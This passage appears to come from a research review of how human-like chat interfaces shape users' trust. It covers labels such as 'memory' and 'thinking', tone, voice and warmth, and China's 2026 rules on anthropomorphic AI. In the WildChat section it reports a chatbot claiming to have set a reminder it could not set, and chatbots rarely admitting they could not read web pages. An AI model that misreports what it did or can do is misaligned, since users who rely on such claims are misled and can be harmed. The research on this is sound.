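A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of the confident reasoning chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Yet average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral chains, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect of confident language on how people read the reasoning.

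Park and colleagues plausibly conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny, but their figures probably overstate how many real errors it hides. On average, people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed chains. That is higher than the rate for any of the three tones, so the rates for tone seem to include chains without flaws. Part of the drop in reports with confident wording could therefore be due to fewer false alarms. Still, the drop was largest for chains with missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did hide some real flaws.

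Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have accepted fewer verdicts if they had seen none. Moral questions also lack the clear right answers that chemistry problems have. And participants had to look for an error before they rated their trust, whereas most users of a chat product never look for one.

### The word, the wait and the text

The thinking-pane experiment changed the wait, the animation and the text together, but the text probably caused most of the rise in the understanding-and-trust score. Both panes lasted five seconds, but only the one with the expertise text raised the score significantly above the score without a pane. In Tan's experiment, a wait with no text left trust unchanged. However, this inference combines two studies with different tasks and scales, and the scores for the two kinds of text did not differ significantly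 from each other.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) combined "thinking dots" and a waiting time with other cues, including small talk and a friendly tone. If the whole set makes a chatbot seem more human, nobody can tell how much the dots contributed.

The virtual-reality experiment in *Wait for It* (2026) isolated a waiting cue. Participants rated an AI agent as less human-like when it displayed a loading spinner (3.00 out of 5) than when it made gestures (3.83). But the experiment compared images and movements, not words.

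*Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024), an online study with 194 people, comes closest to testing the effect of wording. It tested a message that gave a reason for the chatbot's delay. The message increased trust when the chatbot replied immediately but had no effect when its delays varied. This is surprising if the message worked by making a wait look like thought, because an immediate reply leaves hardly any wait to explain. The study compared having a message with having none, so it can't show whether "thinking" has a different effect from "processing" or "loading".

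In a separate paper, Palod's colleague Subbarao Kambhampati and others have urged researchers to stop calling the intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking". They may be right that the name is inaccurate, but the experiment with the science problems varied the text, not its name, so it provides no evidence that a different name would have changed how many wrong answers people accepted.

No published experiment appears to change only the label while keeping the answers, the wait and the text the same, so whether the word "thinking" causes over-trust is untested. Even without a label, nearly a third of the people who noticed a delay in Tan's experiment thought of deliberation or processing. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) describes research in which a typing indicator made a chatbot seem more socially present to novice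 users. A product that dropped the word but kept a pulsing dot could therefore leave much of the impression intact.

The word "Thinking" might matter more when people are unsure why they are waiting. After 20 seconds of a pulsing cursor, some of Tan's participants wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Either "Thinking" or "Loading" would rule that out, but "Thinking" would also suggest that the time was going into a better answer. Researchers could test this by comparing the two labels after short and long waits. If people accepted more wrong answers with "Thinking" than with "Loading", but only after long waits, designers would have a reason to change the label only on slow replies.

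## Interviews, surveys and chat logs: what users believe about assistants and memory

Interviews, surveys and chat logs can show what people already believe about chat assistants and what they do with the answers, but they can't isolate the effect of a word as an experiment can. People's beliefs about an assistant's memory vary widely. Many are wrong, and some of the wrong ones probably make people more careful.

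### Four ideas of how memory works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding stored text to a model's input.) The participants were aged 19 to 27, and most were students. They had four main ideas of what the memory feature does.

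Some users thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for one conversation. They believed that ChatGPT forgot everything when they opened a new window, and some opened one on purpose when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This belief is wrong when Memory is on, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can give people a false sense of security, so they may disclose private things that they expect to disappear. The same belief should make people rely less on ChatGPT's recall. Someone who thinks that every chat starts from nothing will mention a penicillin allergy again before asking about a sore throat.

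Others thought memory added their conversations to the model's training data. This is also wrong, because saving a memory doesn't change the model, though OpenAI may separately train on people's chats. The belief mostly lowers trust, since people who hold it fear their private or unpublished work could reach other users. But it could also raise trust in the advice, because a user who thinks the model itself has learned about the allergy might expect every answer to take it into account.

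A third group described memory as an active process. One participant thought the model analyses what the user says, extracts the points it needs to remember and stores them separately. This is close to what ChatGPT does, but a fairly accurate idea of the mechanism can still lead to over-trust. Someone who believes the model picks out what matters can easily assume it has saved an allergy they mentioned. The same belief can make people more worried about privacy, because a system that analyses what they say may also infer things they never told it.

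Finally, many participants said they didn't know how memory worked. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and another, who did AI research, had never used it. When people ask for medical advice, not knowing may be the safest of the four, if it leads them to repeat important facts. But it doesn't help them control what ChatGPT keeps. One participant had switched the feature on and never opened the page for managing memories.

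The interviews were mainly about privacy, so these effects on advice are predictions based on participants' beliefs, not measured results. Interviews with eighteen young, well-educated people can show that a belief exists, but not how common it is.

Most interviewees described memory as buffers, training data or stored text, rather than as something like a person remembering. This suggests that the word "memory" doesn't simply make users imagine a human mind, though the interviews also can't show where their beliefs came from. Human comparisons appeared more in what interviewees hoped for. One wanted an assistant that would be like someone who knows them, and another expected to have to explain less because ChatGPT would understand them better. That hope is risky because a user who stops mentioning details depends on the product to store and retrieve them.

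People who underestimate memory can also misjudge the answers they get. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also put the same questions to the underlying models without any user history. When asked for companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time without user history, but only 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

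A user who thinks each chat starts from scratch could mistake a suggestion tailored to them for one the assistant would give anyone. If the same suggestion came up in a second chat, they might even take it as independent confirmation. Memory may not explain the whole difference between the chat product and the bare model, because the product can add other instructions and context. About half of the people who started the survey dropped out, so those who finished may not be typical users.

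### Expecting a memory that isn't there

Users can also make the opposite mistake and expect a chatbot to remember conversations it has no access to. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for this mistake in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot had no user accounts and kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so the interviewees who thought of memory as a buffer would have been right about this chatbot.

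The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code, looking for signs that the user expected something the chatbot couldn't do. They then read the conversations the models had flagged and found such signs in 450. In 221 of these, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read web pages. Only eight of the 450 involved an earlier session.

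That is fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It is a minimum, because the automatic search may have missed some cases and only people who had used the chatbot before could make this mistake. O'Brien and colleagues also left out users who mentioned an earlier conversation but pasted in the relevant parts, since they apparently didn't expect the chatbot to remember. Even so, the mistake seems to have been rare among these users, many of whom probably worked in computing.

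The chatbot's replies varied. When one user asked to be reminded of an instruction they had given earlier, the chatbot explained that each interaction was "stateless" and that they would have to provide the information again. When another asked for a new version of the "previous programming problem", it requested more detail without mentioning that it couldn't see that problem. A third user explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The chatbot asked whether they would like to continue, which could only strengthen the mistaken belief that it remembered the conversation.

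The word "memory" on a settings page probably didn't cause these mistakes, since this chatbot had no memory feature. Some users may have come to expect memory from using ChatGPT. Others may have treated the exchange like a conversation with a person, where it is normal to refer to what somebody said yesterday. Some may not have been mistaken, since a user might ask "Do you remember our last convo?" to find out whether the chatbot does.

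Another request in the same logs fits the ordinary meaning of "assistant" better than any of these eight. A user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days. The chatbot replied that it had set one for 2 p.m., although it couldn't send reminders. The log doesn't show whether the user relied on it, but anyone who did would probably have missed the call.

Across all the misconceptions, the chatbot explicitly said that it couldn't do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. It did so in 62.9% of those where the user wanted a picture or other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those where the user expected it to read a web page. People also repeated web-page requests more often. The 62 conversations about non-text output each came from a different internet address, but 18% of the addresses with web-page requests had them in more than one conversation.

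O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people correct a mistaken belief when they can see the failure. An invented summary of a web page is harder to spot than a missing picture because it looks much like a real summary. They also point out that people whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the chatbot. If the first explanation is right, users should be slow to correct mistaken beliefs about memory, since its failures are also hard to see, but eight cases are too few to test this.

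### How well ChatGPT's notes match what users said

ChatGPT does keep notes, so it is more useful to ask how far users can depend on them. Dash and colleagues audited data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained it under the European Union's data-protection law. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, and all had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. Sixty-five had saved memories, about 32 each on average, but only 25 had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. Several of the Chinese interviewees objected to unprompted saving and wanted to approve each memory first.

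The audit found that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, but it measured shared words rather than accuracy. If a user writes "my son is allergic to penicillin" and ChatGPT saves a note that the user is allergic to penicillin, most of the words match but the note is dangerously wrong. Dash and colleagues also included earlier memories in the text they compared the notes with, so a mistake that ChatGPT carried over from one note to the next would count as a match. When they compared the notes only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the figure fell to 63%.

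Their other check was better suited to finding mistakes. They had a language model judge how well the user's history supported each note:

| Support for the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| The user said it, or something close to it | 77% |
| It follows logically from what the user said | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
| No support, or a contradiction | 4% |

ChatGPT saved one weakly supported note that a user likes Nirvana, based on the user's request for similar bands. The bottom two rows add up to about three doubtful notes for each person with saved memories. Some of the unsupported notes may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see. The notes came from ChatGPT's older memory system, and the newer one could be more or less accurate.

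A user who assumes that ChatGPT's notes roughly match what they said will therefore usually be right. But the notes may still leave out important things the user said, and the audit did not check for such omissions. A missing allergy, for example, matters far more than a doubtful note about the user's taste in music.

An accurate note doesn't guarantee a good answer either. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that old questions about combustion kept turning up in material for an unrelated course. Another complained that ChatGPT kept rewriting some code to fit the first version of a request, although the cause may have been the current conversation, not saved memory. A third pointed out that ChatGPT shows when it updates a memory but not which memories it used for an answer. Without that information, users can't easily learn from experience when the feature works.

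### Assistants, tools and encyclopedias

Users don't have to adopt a company's metaphor for its product. In *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design*, Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026) searched archived company websites for statements of what each product "is". OpenAI's site had described ChatGPT as a "superassistant" for every member of a team. In 2024, the researchers asked 100 American users to complete the sentence "ChatGPT is … because …" twice. A few months later, about 300 other users each rated 30 of the answers from 1 to 5 for how well each matched their experience.

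The highest-rated answer was that ChatGPT is a tool, because people can use it for work (4.36). An encyclopedia (3.94), a toolbox (3.90) and two versions of a library (3.88 and 3.86) followed. Seven of the users' own metaphors contained the word "assistant", and all seven were in the top quarter of the ratings. Of the 21 company metaphors for ChatGPT, Twitter and YouTube that Bullock and colleagues examined, "assistant" was the only one that several users had also come up with and that other users consistently rated highly.

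People seem to find both "tool" and "assistant" fitting, perhaps because the words describe different aspects of the product. The survey can't show whether users took "assistant" from OpenAI, because it is an ordinary word and companies had used it for other software long before ChatGPT.

The popularity of "tool" and "encyclopedia" also doesn't show that users are cautious. Because editors check an encyclopedia's articles before publishing them, someone who thinks of ChatGPT as an encyclopedia might accept its facts more readily than someone who thinks of it as an assistant, even though "encyclopedia" is a much less human metaphor. The toolbox metaphor is more cautious, because the reason given for it was that ChatGPT can help "if you know how to use it". People rated each metaphor together with its reason, so the high score for "tool" may largely mean that they find ChatGPT useful at work.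 The survey didn't measure whether anyone accepted wrong answers.

People within the United States also disagreed about some metaphors. Black respondents gave an average rating of 3.92 to "a compass", a metaphor for guiding people through information, while white respondents gave it 2.43. Each metaphor had only about 50 ratings in total, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. But if differences like this are real, a single wording for the whole country would suit some users much better than others.

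### Crediting ChatGPT with a mind

People can call ChatGPT a tool and still believe that it thinks. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower than adult humans. They rated it lower for experience, which covers feelings and sensations, than everything except robots. The ratings were the same whether people had read a news story that described language models in human terms or in computing terms.

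In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined how beliefs about an AI's mental states relate to trust and reliance. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The ratings formed two groups, which the researchers call intelligence and experience. Ratings for intelligence, which included memory, reasoning and planning, averaged 59, while those for experience, which included happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. The researchers asked about consciousness separately.

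The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. In fact, the choices came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. The beliefs were related to trust and reliance in different ways:

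- People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often.
- People who credited it with more experience took its advice less often, though this association was weaker.
- People who thought it more conscious said that they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often. If anything, they took it slightly less.

The idea of seeing a system as human-like is therefore too broad to predict reliance. The result for experience also fits the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which viewers of the companion video credited language models with more emotion and trusted their outputs least. The result for consciousness shows that rating scales can mislead, because a survey of stated trust alone would have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people follow it.

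Only the association with intelligence bears on "memory" and "thinking". It doesn't show that either word increases reliance, because memory was only one of ten ratings that Colombatto and colleagues combined. Cause and effect could also be reversed, or both could have a common cause. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT has reason to call it intelligent and to take its advice. In that case, a product name would have little to do with either.

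The study also gives a rough measure of calibration. When an answer presented as ChatGPT's differed from their own, people switched to it 58% of the time. The published averages imply that they switched about 60% of the time when the advice was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Their final answers were right 63% of the time, no better than their initial ones.

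People who switched more often therefore probably accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. This barely lowered their accuracy in this task, because the advice was as good as their own guesses. The same habit would improve their answers with a more reliable assistant and worsen them with a less reliable one. People who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing to take it, but they had little chance to find out how good it was, since they answered only 40 questions and got no feedback on their answers.

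### Questioning an answer

Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations questioned answers at an overall rate of 28.7%, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned more than 70% of those answers.

Conversations about technical help were the most likely to be in this top tenth (14.0%), followed by those seeking information (12.4%), while those about writing were much less likely (5.2%). One possible reason is that users can run code to see whether it fails, but can't test a cover letter that way. The product's name is the same for every task, so it can't explain these differences. It could still raise or lower scrutiny across all tasks, but the logs have no comparison that would show this.

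The overall rate is also only a rough measure of effective checking. It misses what users looked up elsewhere, and it includes those who just asked "Are you sure?", even though the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. The data probably aren't typical of private use either, because they come from conversations that people shared publicly or agreed to donate.

Users may also accept an answer because checking it is hard. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.5% had a link or other source in the records. Both figures are approximate, because the software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time and the records may omit some sources that users saw on screen. Still, people who wanted to see the evidence often had to ask for it or search for it themselves.

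Users were somewhat more likely to challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it came with a reasoning trace than when it didn't. They might have found flaws in the reasoning, or they might equally have used reasoning models for harder questions, where the answers were more often wrong. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

People may rely on an assistant for reasons unrelated to how they picture it. One of the memories that Dash and colleagues quote describes a user who depends heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they are short of money and can't easily see their doctors. A single memory can't show how common this is, but someone in that position might follow advice they don't fully trust, and renaming the product would not make it easier for them to see a doctor.

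## Tests of less human-like interfaces

If human-like presentation makes people over-trust chat assistants, removing some of it should help. Researchers have tested versions without a voice, without the word "I" and with less warmth, and one team showed users ten answers instead of the usual one. Some of these changes affected how human-like the system seemed or how accurate people thought it was. None of the tests showed that users rejected more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

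### "I found" and "the system found"

The largest test is *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. About half the participants only read the answers, and the rest also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. Separately, about half got answers that began "Here's what I found", and the others got "Here's what the system found". The answers were otherwise worded identically.

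The voice made the system seem more human-like, though by less than a point on a scale that went up to 25, and people who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. The word "I" had no effect on how human-like the system seemed and no overall effect on rated accuracy. Neither change affected how trustworthy people found the system overall. Neither affected whether people said they would check an answer elsewhere, with one minor exception for travel questions.

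The effect on accuracy ratings may be small. Participants gave about 43,000 ratings in total, enough to make even a slight difference statistically significant.

Cohn and colleagues also did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it is unclear whether lower ratings would have been an improvement. At least one answer contained a mistake. When participants asked whether cancer is hereditary, the system replied that inherited genetic changes may cause up to 10% of cancers, and that "your risk of getting cancer is increased" as a result. That doesn't follow for any particular person. If the voice made people more likely to miss mistakes like this, it would be evidence of over-trust, but the analysis grouped the answers by topic, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

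"I" did matter for two of the topics. Answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky with "I", while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes medication advice sound expert but career advice sound like personal opinion. Replacing "I" with less human-like wording everywhere could therefore reduce over-trust in answers about medication but increase it in answers about careers.

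This was a weak test of removing human-like language because it changed only who had "found" the answer, in an opening phrase that participants may have learned to skip. Every version also looked like a conversation, with answers displayed in speech bubbles after three dots had appeared for a second and a half.

Age did not change the effects of these cues. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. The youngest (18 to 26) found the system less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than older people did, but the voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy in every generation. The use of "I" again had no general effect.

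In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the system as more human-like also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. But the voice raised human-likeness without raising overall trustworthiness, so this correlation doesn't show that a less human-like system would earn less trust. The correlation may be partly due to the questionnaire, because competence was one of the five qualities in the human-likeness score, and anyone who thought the system competent would probably have rated it highly on both measures.

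### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied competence separately from more social qualities. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 exchanges with chatbots running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the others, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what somebody feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every second exchange.

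| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | Not significant |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth affected both, but mainly how human it seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more. Colombatto and colleagues similarly found that people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT did not take its advice more often.

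On these figures, reducing an assistant's warmth from maximal to minimal while keeping its answers as detailed and well organised would lower trust by 0.6 points. Nearly all of that drop comes between medium and minimal warmth. Going from maximal to medium lowered trust by less than 0.1 points, which was not significant. If real products behave the same way, a company that only told its assistant to be less effusive would probably see no change in trust. Users would still base most of their trust on how competent the assistant seemed.

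In this experiment, the researchers asked the model to display competence and measured people's impressions of its answers, not whether the answers were correct. A fluent answer can seem competent and still be wrong, and a designer who removes its friendliness does not correct it.

A bigger drop in trust wouldn't necessarily improve calibration either, because an impersonal tone is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If a plainer interface cut both rates by ten percentage points, users would avoid two wrong answers but lose eight right ones. They would do better if their doubts led them to check answers before rejecting them. But Cohn and colleagues found that removing the voice or the "I" did not generally make people more inclined to check.

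### Ten answers at once

Showing users several answers to the same question can warn them of uncertainty in a way that a change of tone can't, because an uncertain model's answers often contradict each other. It also makes the system seem less like a person, who would normally give one reply.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, studied 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers together, and another ten with similar sentences marked in matching colours. After each display they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human-like the system seemed.

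Neither the extra answers nor the colours had a significant effect on any of the three. With 19 participants, anything but a large effect would probably have gone undetected. Participants also kept the same question throughout, so half had already seen 20 answers to it before they judged the single one. Most already had little tendency to attribute human qualities to machines, which left little for the design to reduce. Reliance was measured only by questionnaire, not by whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, so the study is most useful as a source of ideas for a larger experiment.

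The interviews suggest that such an experiment might have mixed results. One participant, who had seen conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", which is the reaction a designer would hope for. But another said the variety made the system seem very lifelike, and a third took differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge. Someone who had asked for advice about work and life trusted the system more with ten answers, for the poor reason that there was always something to approve of.

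Agreement between the answers caused a different problem. A participant who got the same main answer every time said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model generated the wrong answer more often than the right one, and their own example shows that it can. The example is a puzzle that asked which of three unrelated women has an elder brother: Keira, an oldest child with a brother; Clarissa, a youngest child with a brother; or Olive, a youngest child with a sister.

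Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten printed answers begin by naming Keira. One of those eight ends with Clarissa instead, but a user who went with the majority would still have been wrong.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would be much less likely to fail at this puzzle. But current models are still inconsistent. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues described earlier, even the best models did noticeably worse when they had to be right every time. Several answers could therefore still expose some mistakes, but not those a model makes consistently. An argument against the answer, like the ones Palod and colleagues showed their participants, might be quicker to read than nine more answers, but its benefit is also uncertain.

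### Fires, parrots and sliders

Designers have proposed much bigger changes than any of these experiments tested. For example, So and colleagues suggest metaphors that draw attention to the differences between a language model and a person. An interface might present the model as a fire or an energy generator and display how much energy it uses. Another might look like a data centre and show what the system has inferred about the user. They also suggest designs so human-like that they become uncomfortable, such as an office employee who claps loudly after everything the user types.

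So and colleagues haven't tested these ideas with users, and they accept that some would add friction and complicate users' mental models. They argue that friction can be worthwhile, especially when a user is in a vulnerable state. But a fire is an odd choice if the main concern is wrong answers. People can learn from it that computation uses energy, which may be worth knowing, but this doesn't help them spot errors, because a correct answer can use as much energy as an incorrect one.

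They also discuss a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, which at least relates to reliability. People know that parrots repeat words without understanding them, so the metaphor might make users more careful. It might also make them dismiss a correct proof, since they wouldn't expect one from a parrot.

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) recommend building AI systems around sliders, simulations, structured queries and single-task tools, with chat as an optional extra. They mention two existing products as steps in this direction. Anthropic's Claude Design lets users edit a generated design directly, and Google's NotebookLM works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers. They also want companies to stop describing AI as something that "helps" or "collaborates".

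Some less human-like designs could help users calibrate their trust. A user who moves a slider and watches the result change can see how much a conclusion depends on one assumption. NotebookLM's citations give people something to check, and links to sources made people's reliance more appropriate in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But chatbots can provide links too, so that result isn't evidence for getting rid of chat. Ghosh and colleagues themselves worry that references can make users feel that the system has already done the checking for them. They make an argument but report no experiment comparing a chatbot with the alternatives.

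*Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) is closer to the design of existing products. Bhat tried ten prompts on each of six chatbots in early 2025 and recorded features such as warm language, personal names, memory and the gradual typing of answers. The paper proposes ways to counteract these features, but the audit didn't measure how they affect users. It calls the typing animation technically unnecessary because the full answer usually exists almost at once. This is overstated, because models generate text piece by piece and a long answer can take many seconds. Users of the French comparison site were more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared all at once, so removing the animation might well lower trust, presumably in right answers as well as wrong ones.

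*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, suggests a banner warning that the system's confidence in a particular answer is low. This is the review's most promising idea for calibration because the banner, unlike a parrot or a plain label, would appear on some answers and not others. It would help only if those answers were wrong more often than the rest. The review also suggests explaining the system to new users and having chatbots periodically remind people that they are talking to an AI.

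Even a complete redesign of the interface would leave the model's own wording in place. If a company renamed its "Memory" feature, for example, the assistant might still write "I remember". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation. It traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text the model had generated, and could not determine the source of the other 20. Companion apps are meant to seem human, so the proportions may differ for ChatGPT or Claude.

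### What the law requires

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, are mainly about whether users know they are dealing with a machine and whether they become emotionally dependent on it. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

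Providers of these services must tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must repeat this in a pop-up or something equally noticeable. They must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. An earlier draft, described in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, also called for pop-ups at first use and whenever a user logged in again, but the final list of occasions for pop-ups doesn't include these.

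The Measures do not ban human names, voices or words such as "memory" and "thinking". *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) reports that the Measures encourage some human-like services, including companionship for the elderly. The Measures exempt work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. This exemption covers much of what people use chat assistants for, including many tasks where a wrong answer would do harm.

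In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball describes China as the latest jurisdiction to tackle harms from companion apps and chatbots.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI matters when they might otherwise mistake it for a person. It probably does little to calibrate trust in a product like ChatGPT, whose users already know that it is AI. Ghosh and colleagues recall that people felt understood by ELIZA, a simple 1960s therapist program, even though they knew it was a program. A notice that appears with every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

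### What a plainer interface could cost

Many users like the qualities that these proposals would remove. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising warmth from minimal to medium made people rate the chatbot 0.7 points more useful, and warmer chatbots also frustrated them less. A company that made its assistant cold would risk losing customers to a friendlier competitor with the same error rate. Ghosh and colleagues concede that conversation really does help some people with disabilities, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary software. Cohn and colleagues point out that a voice could also do good, for instance by helping patients follow their treatment. If plainer presentation made those patients ignore correct advice, they would be trusting the assistant too little.

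Technical terms can also explain less than the words they replace. From "memory", people can at least infer that a product may keep what they type. "Persistent context" might be more exact, but many users wouldn't know what it meant and could make a worse guess. One of Inie and colleagues' participants made such a guess about the term "weighted networks".

A machine-like appearance can suggest accuracy. The career questions give some direct evidence of this, since people thought the advice more accurate when "the system" had found it. One of Swoopes's participants saw ten matching answers and supposed that the model might be using a reliable database. People are used to calculators and databases that give the same correct result every time. They might expect the same reliability from a language model behind a grey form with sliders and a table of figures, though it would still make the same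 mistakes as in a chat.

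## Evidence across countries, and whether localising the words changes calibration

Most experiments on human-like wording and design took place in a single country, usually the United States. The largest multi-country experiment covered ten countries and found that making a chatbot more human-like did not increase trust overall, although the effect may have differed between countries. Nobody appears to have tested whether a local word for "memory" or "thinking" changes how many wrong answers people accept.

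### The same chatbot in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first recruited 1,100 people, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics.

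About 68% still rated it somewhat or completely human-like, while 25% rated it machine-like. The average was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

This gap is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to culture. The researchers had not predicted the two groups of countries and only noticed them in the data. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, as Duncker found when Māori students gave a digital library top marks after struggling with it. GPT-4o may write more naturally in some languages than in others, so the chatbot may also have differed between countries. Ratings tended to be higher in countries that are culturally further from the United States, but with only ten countries that correlation (0.52) could easily be due to chance.

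The researchers also asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale. The percentages for the comments are rough, because a language model sorted them into categories and human raters often disagreed about those categories.

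Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a chatbot seems human because of how it writes and responds, and that an illusion of sentience has little to do with it. The question may have encouraged that result, though. When explaining why a chatbot seemed human, participants may have named the cues they noticed and left out the conclusions they drew from them.

Still, if people judge human-likeness mainly by how the conversation goes, the name of a settings page probably contributes very little to it.

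### A more human-like version in six countries

For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability separately, which gave four versions. In the human-like presentation, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. In the machine-like presentation, it had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality, while the other kept to facts and the task.

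On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both human-like presentation and sociability 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither. Human-like presentation alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone 0.18, so the two effects seem to add up. Neither made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. That may explain the results for trust, since Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot's apparent competence affected trust far more than its warmth did.

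The country figures do not clearly support the claim in the paper's abstract that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country. The version with both sets of features had a significant effect on rated human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so there may be smaller effects in the other three countries.

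To measure trust in behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot:

1. The participant received 100 points, which were worth real money.
2. The participant sent the chatbot any number of them, from none to all.
3. The researchers tripled the points sent.
4. The chatbot decided how many to give back.

The amounts people sent to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference larger than 0.2. Averaged over the six countries, human-like design therefore had at most a small effect on this kind of trust. It also did not significantly raise the trust people reported.

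People did engage more with the most human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. This is a difference in the number of messages according to the paper's text, but in their length according to its chart caption. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, which could have led people to write more in return.

### Brazil and Japan

An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust, and people were more willing to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, people who got the human-like presentation without the warmth reported less trust and were less willing to use the chatbot again than those who got the most machine-like version.

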